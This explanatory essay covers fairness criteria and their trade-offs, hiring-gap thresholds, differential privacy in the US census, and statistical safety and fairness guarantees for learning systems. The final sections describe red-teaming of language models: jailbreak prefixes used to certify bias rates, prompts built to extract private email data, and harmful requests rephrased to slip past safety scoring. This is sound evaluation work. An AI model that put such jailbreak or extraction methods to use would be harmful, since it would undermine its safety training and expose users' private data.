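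Finer scores would allow a less crude method, such as a different cut-off for each group. Chouldechova also found that with COMPAS, where the base rates are closer together, letting the PPV vary by a few points allows a wide range of error rates. But calibration is harder to combine with equal error rates. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that it can be combined with equalising only one error rate, and that the result is no better than randomising some of an existing program's predictions. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* calls this randomising "intuitively disturbing".

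The best defence of equalising errors, which Raghavan quotes, is that it gives developers a reason to collect better data, because they can no longer leave one group with poor predictions. In the example, better data could in principle cut group A's false positives from 100 to 25 without missing any more people who would reoffend, whereas without it the constraint leads to the lottery.

A program can also leave some decisions to a person. If the court's program referred to a judge all 500 people in group A whom it would label high risk, the base rate among the rest of group A would be 100/500 = 20%, the same as in group B. The theorem would then no longer rule out satisfying every condition for the people the program still labels. As Raghavan notes of such schemes, the theorem would still apply to the whole process, including the judge's decisions.

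### Ranking the criteria by context

The harm an error does depends on what happens to the person as a result. If the same table came from a clinic where a high-risk label led to a second scan, sick people in both groups would be equally likely to be missed, and a false alarm would take up an afternoon. The clinic could reasonably prioritize equal false negative rates and use the program. A court that locks people up has much more reason to care about false positives, and the program does badly on that criterion.

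The ranking also depends on who is asked. A judge wants to know how much to trust a score, which favours calibration. A defendant who would not reoffend cares about the false positive rate, and a possible victim cares about the false negative rate. ProPublica, replying to Northpointe, wrote that the program might serve judges well but looked very different to the people it had wrongly classified. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of the decision-maker, such as profit. Researchers have surveyed the public and built tools that let people explore the trade-offs, but Raghavan finds no consensus on which criterion should come first. Someone with authority therefore has to choose among the criteria that suit the context.

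### Requiring only calibration

Hedden argues that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In one room, 12 coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 have a 12.5% chance. In the other, 10 have a 60% chance and 10 have a 40% chance. If the coins land heads at the labelled rates, each room has 10 heads out of 20, so the base rates are equal.

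The program is calibrated, but its error rates differ between the two rooms. Its false positive rates are 30% and 40%, its false negative rates 10% and 40%, and its PPVs 75% and 60%. It violates all ten of the other statistical criteria that Hedden considers, yet it treats nobody differently because of their room, and no program could predict better. He concludes that violating these criteria may be evidence of unfairness but is not itself unfair, and that only calibration is "perhaps" necessary for fairness.

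A strong argument against defining fairness as equal error rates is that these rates can change for reasons unrelated to how anyone is treated. Suppose a program that predicts reoffending has a 5% false positive rate for one group. If 500 more people joined that group, none of whom would reoffend or be labeled high-risk, the rate could fall to 3% without any change in the program.

But Hedden himself says that race is not like a room. People enter the rooms at random, whereas race affects where people live, how often police stop them and what goes on their record. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the other criteria are not necessary for every system, but says they may be for some of the most widely used ones. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration isn't necessary either, since people do not usually think a hiring process unfair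 merely because it is not calibrated.

The court's program could also be perfectly calibrated while ignoring everything about people except their group, by giving everyone in group A a 50% score and everyone in group B a 20% score. Hedden can object to this, because he thinks calibration is probably not sufficient and that fairness may also require ignoring group membership. The original labels ignore group membership but aren't calibrated. To calibrate them, the court would have to tell judges that "low risk" means 20% for one group and 5% for the other, which openly uses group membership. If the two requirements conflict, Hedden would rather give up the requirement to ignore group membership.

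Anyone choosing a fairness criterion also needs to say which groups it should compare. COMPAS risk scores were roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica estimated that 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women.

### Looking at the errors

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that predictive parity and calibration concern what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Suppose a jury could convict Black defendants if guilt was more likely than not, but white defendants only if it was beyond reasonable doubt. The rule would be unfair even if jurors were equally accurate about both groups. Hellman thinks a difference between groups in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate can reveal a similar double standard.

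In the example this ratio is 20/20 = 1 for group A and 5/20 = 0.25 for group B, which suggests that the program errs more toward detaining people in group A. Hellman treats such a gap as a reason to suspect unfairness, not proof of it. For instance, the data may be biased, or the program may be compounding an earlier injustice.

There is less reason for suspicion here than the ratios suggest. Hellman's model is the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which compares numbers of people rather than error rates. In both groups, the program makes as many false positives as false negatives, with 100 of each in one group and 40 of each in the other. The ratio of the error rates differs between the groups only because their base rates differ. An auditor should still ask where those base rates came from, and Hellman's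 measure is useful for prompting that question.

Hellman proposes making predictions more accurate, which reduces both kinds of error. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones, and a program that knows a defendant's race could take this into account. Many developers assume that American law forbids using race this way, but Hellman argues that the law is less of a barrier than they think.

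### Changing the decision

Ben Green, whose work Raghavan discusses, thinks the debate starts too late. His "substantive algorithmic fairness" begins by identifying the inequalities behind a decision and the reforms that might remedy them, and only then asks whether an algorithm would help. Others would stop basing punishment on predictions at all, or would treat a high-risk label as a reason to offer support. (Some critics think fairness is the wrong question to ask about algorithms in the first place.)

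Chouldechova's work shows how to measure what such a change would achieve. If a high-risk label adds a fixed time in detention, then among people who would not reoffend, the average detention time differs between the groups by that fixed time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. The gap is 12 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.8 months if the label adds 12 months, and about a day if it adds one week. If the label brings help with housing instead, the false positives are 140 people who receive help they did not need. The false negative rate then matters most, and it is already equal across the groups.

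These measures don't change the error rates, so the mathematical conflict remains, but they make the inequality matter less. A reform that lowered group A's base rate to 20% would remove the conflict, but no software company can deliver that, and courts have to decide defendants' cases in the meantime. Raghavan adds that governments can settle disputes about inequality democratically, while companies may have neither the expertise nor the incentive to address them.

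### What the theorems prove about values

The theorems limit what a specification can require. If base rates differ between groups and a regulator requires a bail program to be calibrated and have equal error rates, only a program that predicts perfectly can comply.

The theorem shows that fair prediction is impossible only if every formula in it is necessary for fairness. Hedden denies that they all are, and Hellman's measure is only a warning sign. The formulas are also only loosely linked to people's welfare. Patty and Penn (2023) show in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* that equal error rates correspond only under certain conditions to envy-freeness, a standard from economics under which nobody would prefer another person's treatment.

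In *Disciplining deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) objects to reading formal trade-offs directly as conflicts of values. The paper is about trade-offs between accuracy and fairness and between accuracy and interpretability, but much of its reasoning also applies to conflicts between fairness criteria. A program is usually only one part of a decision process, and the best program does not always produce the best decisions. In one of Fazelpour's examples, there are two equally common kinds of case. One algorithm errs in 50% of each kind. A second, worse overall, errs in 45% of the first kind and 65% of the second. A human expert errs in 75% of the first kind and 45% of the second. If each case goes to whichever of the expert and the algorithm handles that kind better, the combined error rate is 45% with the worse algorithm and 47.5% with the better one. Similarly, fair components can combine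 into an unfair process, and apparently unfair components can combine into a fair one.

A bank that equalises its lending between groups by approving people who cannot repay may, over time, widen the gap it meant to close, because defaults damage those borrowers' credit.

The formulas may also measure the wrong thing. Suppose the court's table records arrests, and half of each group would reoffend. Police arrest everyone in group A who reoffends, but only 40% of those in group B who do. The base rates of 50% and 20% then differ only because of policing. The true rates are equal, which is one of the theorem's two exceptions. The program labels only 200 people in group B high risk, so it misses at least 300 of the 500 who would reoffend. Its false negative rate for group B is therefore at least 60%, instead of the 20% in the table. Choosing a different criterion would not fix this if the court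 still calculated it from arrests.

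## Setting the threshold and the accepted risk

Two measured false positive rates are almost never exactly equal, so an engineer cannot apply a fairness criterion that requires equal rates until someone decides how large a gap is tolerable. A privacy guarantee needs a limit on how much a publication may reveal about one person, and a safety guarantee needs an acceptable rate of harm. People have to choose these numbers, although they can use mathematics to work out the consequences of each choice.

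### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have tolerated some gap in hiring rates between groups since the 1970s. Under the four-fifths rule, they generally treat a selection procedure as having an adverse impact if it selects any race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a company hires 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the ratio is 45/60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8. The company then has to show that its procedure measures what the job requires.

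The 80% figure comes from a committee on testing that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission convened in 1971. Dan Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005) recounts that 80% was a compromise between 70% and 90%, and that the committee wanted something enforcement staff could calculate without a statistical test. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

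A significance test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, so its result can differ from that of the four-fifths rule. Suppose the company had 20 applicants of each sex and hired 12 men and 9 women. If it had chosen the 21 hires at random, a gap at least that large would have occurred 53% of the time. The company fails the four-fifths rule on almost no evidence, and hiring one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.83, enough to pass. With 200 applicants of each sex and the same hiring rates, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time.

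With large samples, the disagreement can reverse. A company that hires 60% of 10,000 men and 57% of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.95 and passes easily, but the gap amounts to 300 jobs, and chance would produce it less than once in 10,000 tries. Under the guidelines, regulators may disregard a large gap in a small sample and act on a small gap that is statistically and practically significant. The significance test also has a threshold, which is a convention, like the failure probability δ. Many courts look for a gap of two or three standard deviations, and a threshold of two means accepting a false alarm about 5% of the time.

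The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. An employer that accepts 98% of men and 92% of women passes with an acceptance ratio of 0.94, although it rejects women four times as often as men.

### The rule's legal standing

The four-fifths rule is guidance, and a plurality of the Supreme Court described it in 1988 as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can issue binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The law behind the rule is the doctrine of disparate impact, under which employers can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group and isn't needed for the job, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991 without setting a numerical threshold.

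The Trump administration is now trying to get rid of the rule. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional (Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News). The office objected that the guidelines allow employers to be held liable for unequal effects without regard to their likely intent, and so push them to hire by race.

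Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the plan to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

Rescission would not repeal the 1991 statute. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the statute's central question, whether a screening device measures what the job requires, is well suited to AI tools whose rejections even the employer cannot explain. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to such tools. Employers and courts would still have to decide how large a gap must be to raise that question, with less official help. New York City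 makes employers publish a similar ratio for their hiring software but sets no pass mark.

### Differential privacy and ε

In differential privacy, the number is part of the definition. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). A procedure M that contains some randomness is ε-differentially private if

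P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set S of possible results and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. In other words, one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, or privacy-loss budget. At ε = 0 the results would be equally likely whatever the person's data, so they would be perfectly private and useless.

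The tax survey with the coin satisfies this definition. A "yes" is three times as likely from an evader (75%) as from an honest taxpayer (25%), and the reverse holds for a "no", so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, about 1.1. If 30% of people evade tax, hearing a person say "yes" should raise the estimated probability that they are an evader from 30% to 56%. If the surveyor asks again and the person tosses fresh coins, the two values of ε add up and the factor becomes 9. Because ε adds up in this way, engineers treat it as a budget, and each answer uses up part of it.

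A smaller ε protects people's privacy better but makes the results less accurate. The table shows this for a survey of 1,000 people, 30% of whom evade tax, with the coins biased to give each ε.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Chance of a true answer | Typical error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | 32 percentage points |
| 1.1 | 3 times | 75% | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 1.6 points |
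| No protection | unlimited | 100% | 1.4 points |

The first row is useless for estimating tax evasion, and the last exposes everyone. Choosing between the middle two means deciding how much a better estimate is worth to the tax office and how much secrecy is worth to the people who answer.

The guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows or later learns, which older privacy methods could not ensure. But it covers only the effect of changing one person's record. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not that smoker took part. Relatives' records also contain information about each other, and if the records of a family of five all change together, the factor of 3 becomes 3⁵ = 243.

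Differential privacy also does not restrict what an organisation collects. A shop could publish differentially private statistics about purchases that its customers never wanted it to record, and its staff could still read the original records. The parameter ε measures something close to secrecy, one of the three conceptions of privacy that van de Poel distinguishes. It does not give people control over their data or show whether a given use is appropriate.

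### The budget for the 2020 census

US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish data that would identify a respondent, but does not specify how small the risk must be. From 1990 the Bureau relied on swapping some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere, and it kept the swapping rate secret. Its researchers later tested this protection by reconstructing individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census. By matching these to commercial data, they correctly identified 52 million people, 17% of the population. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that guessing would have produced most of the matches between reconstructed and real records.

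The Bureau announced in December 2018 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. The economists John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, and Ian Schmutte had described how a society could choose ε in principle. The mathematics gives the best accuracy available at each level of privacy, and society should stop where a little more accuracy is no longer worth the loss of privacy. Nobody had a reliable measure of how much society values accuracy or privacy.

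A committee of the Bureau's senior officials, the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, chose ε after several rounds of test data and public comment. The test data had an ε of 6 in October 2019 and 12.2 in April 2021. In June 2021 the committee settled on 19.61 for the tables that states use to draw electoral districts, made up of 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for housing. The Bureau used a slightly relaxed definition, which lets the inequality fail by a tiny additional probability. The committee also decided to publish some figures without noise, including each state's total population.

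At ε = 19.61, e^ε is about 330 million, so the formal bound alone guarantees almost nothing. Defenders reply that this is the worst case, in which an attacker exploits every table at once, and that each table used only a small part of the budget. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on how the Bureau divided the budget and what attackers can realistically do, rather than on the total ε.

### Objections to the noise

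People who used the data wanted more accuracy. Alabama sued in 2021, with support from 16 other states, arguing that false population counts would distort its districts. The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, worried about small reservations, where an error of a few dozen people matters a lot. In response, the Bureau changed its method to treat tribal areas as a separate branch when it allocated the privacy budget.

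Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, tested the April data and found errors that depended on an area's racial and partisan make-up. The processing done after noise is added can cause such bias. Suppose a block has no Hispanic residents and the noise is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The Bureau cannot publish a negative count, so it publishes 0 or 2, which is 1 too many on average. Because the state total is fixed, the Bureau must lower the counts in other places. Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2021), in *Census TopDown*, were less worried, and found that the errors mostly cancelled out in districts made up of larger areas.

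danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy, who study the politics of data, argue in *Differential Perspectives* (2022) that the two sides were not really arguing about ε. Many users treated census counts as plain facts, although the Bureau had always had to correct mistakes, fill in missing answers and swap records. boyd and Sarathy call this shared belief a "statistical imaginary". Computer scientists expected people to welcome a method whose workings they could inspect. Instead, the visible noise destroyed the illusion of exact counts, and many users blamed differential privacy for uncertainty that had been there all along. This explains much of the anger, though not all of it, since the bias that Kenny and colleagues measured came from the new method.

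### The courts and the 2026 ban

A three-judge court ruled against Alabama in June 2021, before the Bureau had released the data, and the state later dropped its case. In September 2025, amid what WUSF (2025) described as a growing Republican attack on the 2020 count, two groups of young Republicans in Florida sued. They claimed that differential privacy and the Bureau's estimates for dormitories and nursing homes had deprived Florida of two seats in Congress. Differential privacy could not have done this, because the Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine seats.

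The judges did not reach that question in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026). They dismissed the suit in February because the plaintiffs had missed a four-year deadline by about a month. The plaintiffs then filed a new complaint that dropped the challenge to differential privacy and contested only the Bureau's methods for filling in missing people. In July the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed that complaint too, because the plaintiffs lacked standing and had filed too late. They appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, where the Trump administration asked the justices to uphold the dismissal in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026). The justices were due to discuss the case on 13 November.

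By then the administration had ended the use of differential privacy by other means. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order dated 4 June, forbids the Bureau to add noise to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead "coarsen" its figures, for example by rounding or grouping them, or withhold them as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban covers swapping but does not affect data already published. It attributes the ban to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau plans to release test data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

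Coarse figures can still reveal information about individuals. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) describes a county with two towns, each with a brewery and a bottling company. Suppose the Bureau publishes only totals that combine two firms: 28 employees in the southern town, 32 in brewing, and 20 in the two publicly owned firms, which are the northern brewery and the southern bottler. Adding the last two totals gives 52, which counts the northern brewery twice and each southern firm once. Subtracting the southern total of 28 leaves 24, which is twice the northern brewery's count, so the northern brewery has 12 employees.

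Dwork expects the order to lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection or both, and she attributes it to politics. She cites, among other evidence, a complaint by the Center for Renewing America, which White House budget director Russell Vought founded, that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reported that the administration proposed in September to leave noncitizens without green cards out of the 2030 count. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) lists a citizenship question among the changes under review.

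Census officials have conceded that they cannot publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users blames the order for indefinitely delaying the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey.

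### Acceptable to whom?

Aviation has an explicit accepted rate of harm. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency allows each kind of catastrophic failure in a large aircraft at most about once in a billion flight hours. This limit is derived from the historical rate of serious accidents, which was about one per million flight hours, with about a tenth due to the aircraft's systems. The guidance then "arbitrarily" assumes that an aircraft has 100 potential catastrophic failures, which gives 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

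The EU's AI Act contains no such figure. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider usually makes that judgement first. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt object that this conflates acceptable risk with trustworthiness, since experts then judge only whether the risk is acceptable. A system with acceptable risk can still be untrustworthy. Suppose a benefits office buys software that wrongly rejects one claim in 1,000. An expert might find this acceptable compared with the mistakes of human staff. A claimant also has reason to care whether the office listens to appeals, whether the errors keep falling on people like her, and whether she had any say in the matter.

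They also object that the Act's assessment is pass-or-fail, while trustworthiness comes in degrees and can change after the assessment. They warn that official approval may lead people to trust systems more or less than they should.

### The case for stating a number

The usual reply is that every system in use carries some risk, so somebody accepts a level of it whether or not they write it down. A carmaker that programs a following distance has already assumed how quickly the car ahead might brake. Once such an assumption is public, other people can work out what it implies and object. When the Census Bureau protected its data by swapping, nobody outside the Bureau knew how much it had altered. When it used differential privacy, it published its privacy budget and code, so critics could test its choices before the final release.

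The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) adds a division of labour to this argument. Accountable officials should openly decide how much risk is acceptable and who bears it, and statisticians should find the method that meets that target with the least loss of useful data. Otherwise the choice falls to whichever technical experts are involved. The foundation takes no position on the 2026 order and says officials can legitimately decide to put accuracy first. But the order also restricts the methods, and it sets no target for the risk that remains. The Bureau will still accept some chance of exposing people, and because coarsening has no ε, the public will find it harder to learn how large that chance is.

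A published number helps only people who can tell what it means for them. Most of the people protected by the figure of 19.61 can't interpret it, though anybody with a calculator can check the four-fifths rule. The Bureau set a more useful target for its April 2021 test data. In any area with at least 500 people, it wanted the share of the largest racial or ethnic group to be within five percentage points of the true count at least 95% of the time. The mayor of a town of 400 could see that this target did not cover her town and ask why.

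## Bounding unfair or harmful behaviour from data

The gap measured between two groups in a sample depends partly on chance, so a model can look more or less fair than it is. Once somebody has chosen a fairness criterion, a tolerated gap and a failure probability δ, engineers can calculate how large the true gap might plausibly be, and withhold the model if that exceeds the tolerated gap.

### The Seldonian framework

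Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built this check into the learning algorithm itself. They named their framework after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the most accurate model. A Seldonian algorithm also has to keep the chance of returning a model that misbehaves below a limit the user sets. Suppose a bank wants a program that approves loans:

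1. The bank defines the undesirable behaviour as a function g, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and chooses δ. Here g is the difference between two groups' approval rates minus a tolerated 10 percentage points, and δ is 0.05.
2. The algorithm splits the bank's data into two parts.
3. It uses the first part to choose one candidate, an accurate model that looks likely to pass the test to come. One version doubles the margin of error at this stage to allow for bad luck.
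4. It runs a safety test on the second part, calculating an upper bound on g that has at most a 5% chance of being too low.
5. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The guarantee is P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is the data and a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns. If the bank could collect new data many times and repeat the whole procedure, at most about 5% of the runs would return a model whose true gap exceeds 10 points. The 5% is a share of these runs, not of loan decisions. It is also not the chance that the bank's particular model is unfair, since that model either exceeds the limit or doesn't.

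"No Solution Found" counts as acceptable behaviour, so an algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy the guarantee. Among the models that are returned, more than 5% can break the limit. If every candidate had a true gap just above 10 points, the test might still pass one in 20, and every model the bank used would then break the limit.

The bank needs to define unfairness, but it doesn't need to know which models are unfair. In one version, described on the *AI Safety* page of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Thomas works, the user types a rule such as |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1 to limit the difference in false negative rates between men and women. The user should get "No Solution Found" if they demand two criteria that conflict or have too little data, but the output doesn't show which of the two is the cause.

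### How much data a bound needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured average is likely to be from its true value. For n independent yes-or-no decisions, the chance that the measured approval rate is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The bank splits its δ of 0.05 equally between the two groups, so it sets this expression to 0.025 and gets t = √(ln 80 / (2n)).

Suppose the second part of the data contains 1,000 people from each group, and the candidate's approval rates differ by 2 points. Then t is 4.7 points. Each group's rate could be off by that much in the unfavourable direction, so the upper bound on the gap is 2 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 11.4 points, which is above 10, so certification fails. With 10,000 people per group, t is 1.5 points, the bound is about 5 points, and the same model passes.

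The table shows how many people the test needs if the measured gap stays at 2 points.

| Tolerated gap | δ | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.05 | 1,370 |
| 10 points | 0.000001 | 4,751 |
| 5 points | 0.05 | 9,738 |
| 3 points | 0.05 | 87,641 |

Increasing confidence takes far less extra data than tightening the tolerance. Cutting δ from one in 20 to one in a million takes about three and a half times as many people, while cutting the tolerated gap from 10 points to 3 takes 64 times as many. A certificate with a tiny δ may therefore have a loose tolerance.

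Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds because it holds for any distribution of values within a fixed range. Student's t-test gives tighter bounds by assuming that sample averages follow a bell curve, which is nearly true in large samples. If the bank approved 50% of one group and 48% of the other, the t-test would put the upper bound on the gap at about 6.4 points with 1,000 people per group, and the model would pass. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". In their simulated hiring problem, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000.

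### Grades and insulin

Their main fairness experiment used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict each student's average grade over three semesters, on a four-point scale, from nine entrance exam scores. They defined unfairness as a difference between men and women in the average prediction error, and allowed a difference of up to 0.05 grade points, with δ = 0.05. This definition lets a model predict higher grades for one sex, as long as it doesn't overrate that sex relative to the other.

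Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) underrated women relative to men by 0.27 or 0.28 points. The basic quasi-Seldonian algorithm reduced the gap to 0.03 points, but its predictions were slightly less accurate overall. It predicted each of the 43,303 students' grades after training on all the others, and returned a model every time. Those training sets were almost identical, so the runs were not independent tests of the guarantee.

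A second experiment tested the guarantee better. The researchers predicted whether students would have a GPA of at least 3.0, using five fairness definitions and running 250 trials at each amount of data. The Seldonian algorithms broke the chosen limit in fewer than 5% of trials under every definition, while two well-known fairness methods each failed under at least one. Some limits were loose, though, such as the 15-percentage-point gap allowed for demographic parity.

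The insulin experiment used a simulator of human metabolism. People with type 1 diabetes use a formula to decide how much insulin to inject before a meal, and too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The algorithm could change a patient's formula only if the data gave enough confidence that the change would not make low blood sugar more prevalent. Across 200 trials, it found improvements with one to five months of data and never made low blood sugar more prevalent. A standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

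In this experiment g compares the new formula with the old one, so a patient whose original formula was dangerous could get an equally dangerous one without violating the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues presented both applications as proofs of principle and did not propose the insulin algorithm for clinical use.

### What researchers have built since

UMass' *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* provides software for Seldonian algorithms. It also lists machine-checked proofs of the guarantees and extensions to changing environments, deliberately corrupted data and cities with different demographics. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) extends the method to the later effects of a decision.

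Two methods from 2025 apply the framework to newer kinds of model, both using the t-test. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, deal with representations, the lists of numbers into which a model converts text or images so that other people can build on them. The guarantee has to cover every model later built on these numbers, so they train an adversary to guess each person's group from them. If the best possible adversary produces only a small gap between groups, no other model can produce a larger one. The proof assumes this best adversary, but in practice the researchers use the best one they can train. In their experiments, six competing methods either exceeded the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately than theirs.

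Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety test to the training of language models. People compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmfulness, and the researchers train a separate model to score each quality. They then train the language model to be as helpful as possible, and release it only if they are confident that its average harm score is below a limit. With the allowed probability of failure, δ, set to 0.1, 30 trials produced no unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only 4% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower, although the trials resampled the same data.

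The guarantee covers an average of scores from a learned model, so thousands of harmless answers could offset a few very harmful ones. A harmful answer that the model scores as harmless isn't counted as harmful. The guarantee also assumes users will send the same mix of prompts as in training, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

### Conformal risk control

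Conformal risk control adjusts a single setting of an existing model. Suppose a hospital's program marks possible tumours on scans, and a lower cut-off makes it mark more of them. The hospital wants the program to miss no more than 5% of a patient's tumours on average. For each cut-off, the hospital adds up the share of tumours missed on each of 999 scans that doctors have already checked. It then adds 1, to allow for missing everything on the next scan, and divides by 1,000. The result must be at most 0.05, so the hospital picks the highest cut-off at which the shares add up to 49 or less.

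According to the theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the expected loss on the next scan is then at most 5%. This is an average over the scans the hospital might have used for calibration as well as over the next scan. A hospital with an unlucky calibration set could therefore average a loss above 5% for as long as it keeps that cut-off. A Seldonian guarantee limits the probability of this to δ, but this theorem sets no such limit.

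The theorem has two conditions. First, the new scan must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that no order of the scans is more likely than another. Second, lowering the cut-off must never increase the loss. A loss that counts only misses meets the second condition, but one that also counts false alarms does not, because marking more spots creates more false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without the second condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

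One remedy is to replace each loss with the largest loss at that cut-off or any lower one. This restores the guarantee but can make the program far too cautious if the loss rises and falls a lot. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee can instead depend on stability, which roughly means that one extra case barely changes the chosen setting. Engineers must then show that their procedure is stable.

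### Certificates for language models

Nobody can test a language model on every prompt, so certificates for these models cover a distribution of prompts, meaning a stated way of generating them at random. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) start with two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as requests to complete the same sentence about a man's or a woman's profession. They add the same random prefix to both, and a detector checks the two answers for bias. After 50 random prefixes, the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, gives a 95% confidence range for how often the answers are unbiased. Even if all 50 results are unbiased, the range only shows that the true rate is at least about 93%, because a model with a true rate of 93% would still produce 50 unbiased results in a row about 3% of the time.

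The most revealing test used scrambled mixtures of jailbreaks as prefixes. Jailbreaks are texts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The table gives averages over 250 pairs of prompts about professions.

| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, one fixed jailbreak | Certified range, mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
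| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 41.0% | 22–42% |

These models are old, but the GPT-4 results show what the method adds. GPT-4 looked almost perfect on both ordinary tests, yet the certified range suggests that at least 4% of the mixed prefixes produced bias. At that rate, a user who tried 50 of them would have an 87% chance of getting at least one biased result.

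Each certificate holds only for one pair of prompts and one way of generating prefixes. It does not cover the questions people usually ask, or an attacker who searches for the worst prefix instead of drawing one at random. Each certificate also depends on the detector, which agreed with human judgements of bias in 76% of cases on this dataset. A model that refuses to answer either prompt counts as unbiased.

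A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt differently the second time. Differences between the answers to a pair of prompts may therefore not come from the group. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that tests using such pairs tacitly assume that they do. One remedy is to use the same random numbers for both answers, which requires control over how the model generates text.

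*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers a programming language for writing such distributions, so that other people can inspect and change them. One of its programs generates driving scenes for Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images. For right turns in the rain, Qwen-VL gave incorrect or unsafe answers at least 90% of the time. Another program tests the language model Qwen-3 (4B) with prompts designed to extract private email information. The model's chance of revealing it was at least 24%, with 95% confidence.

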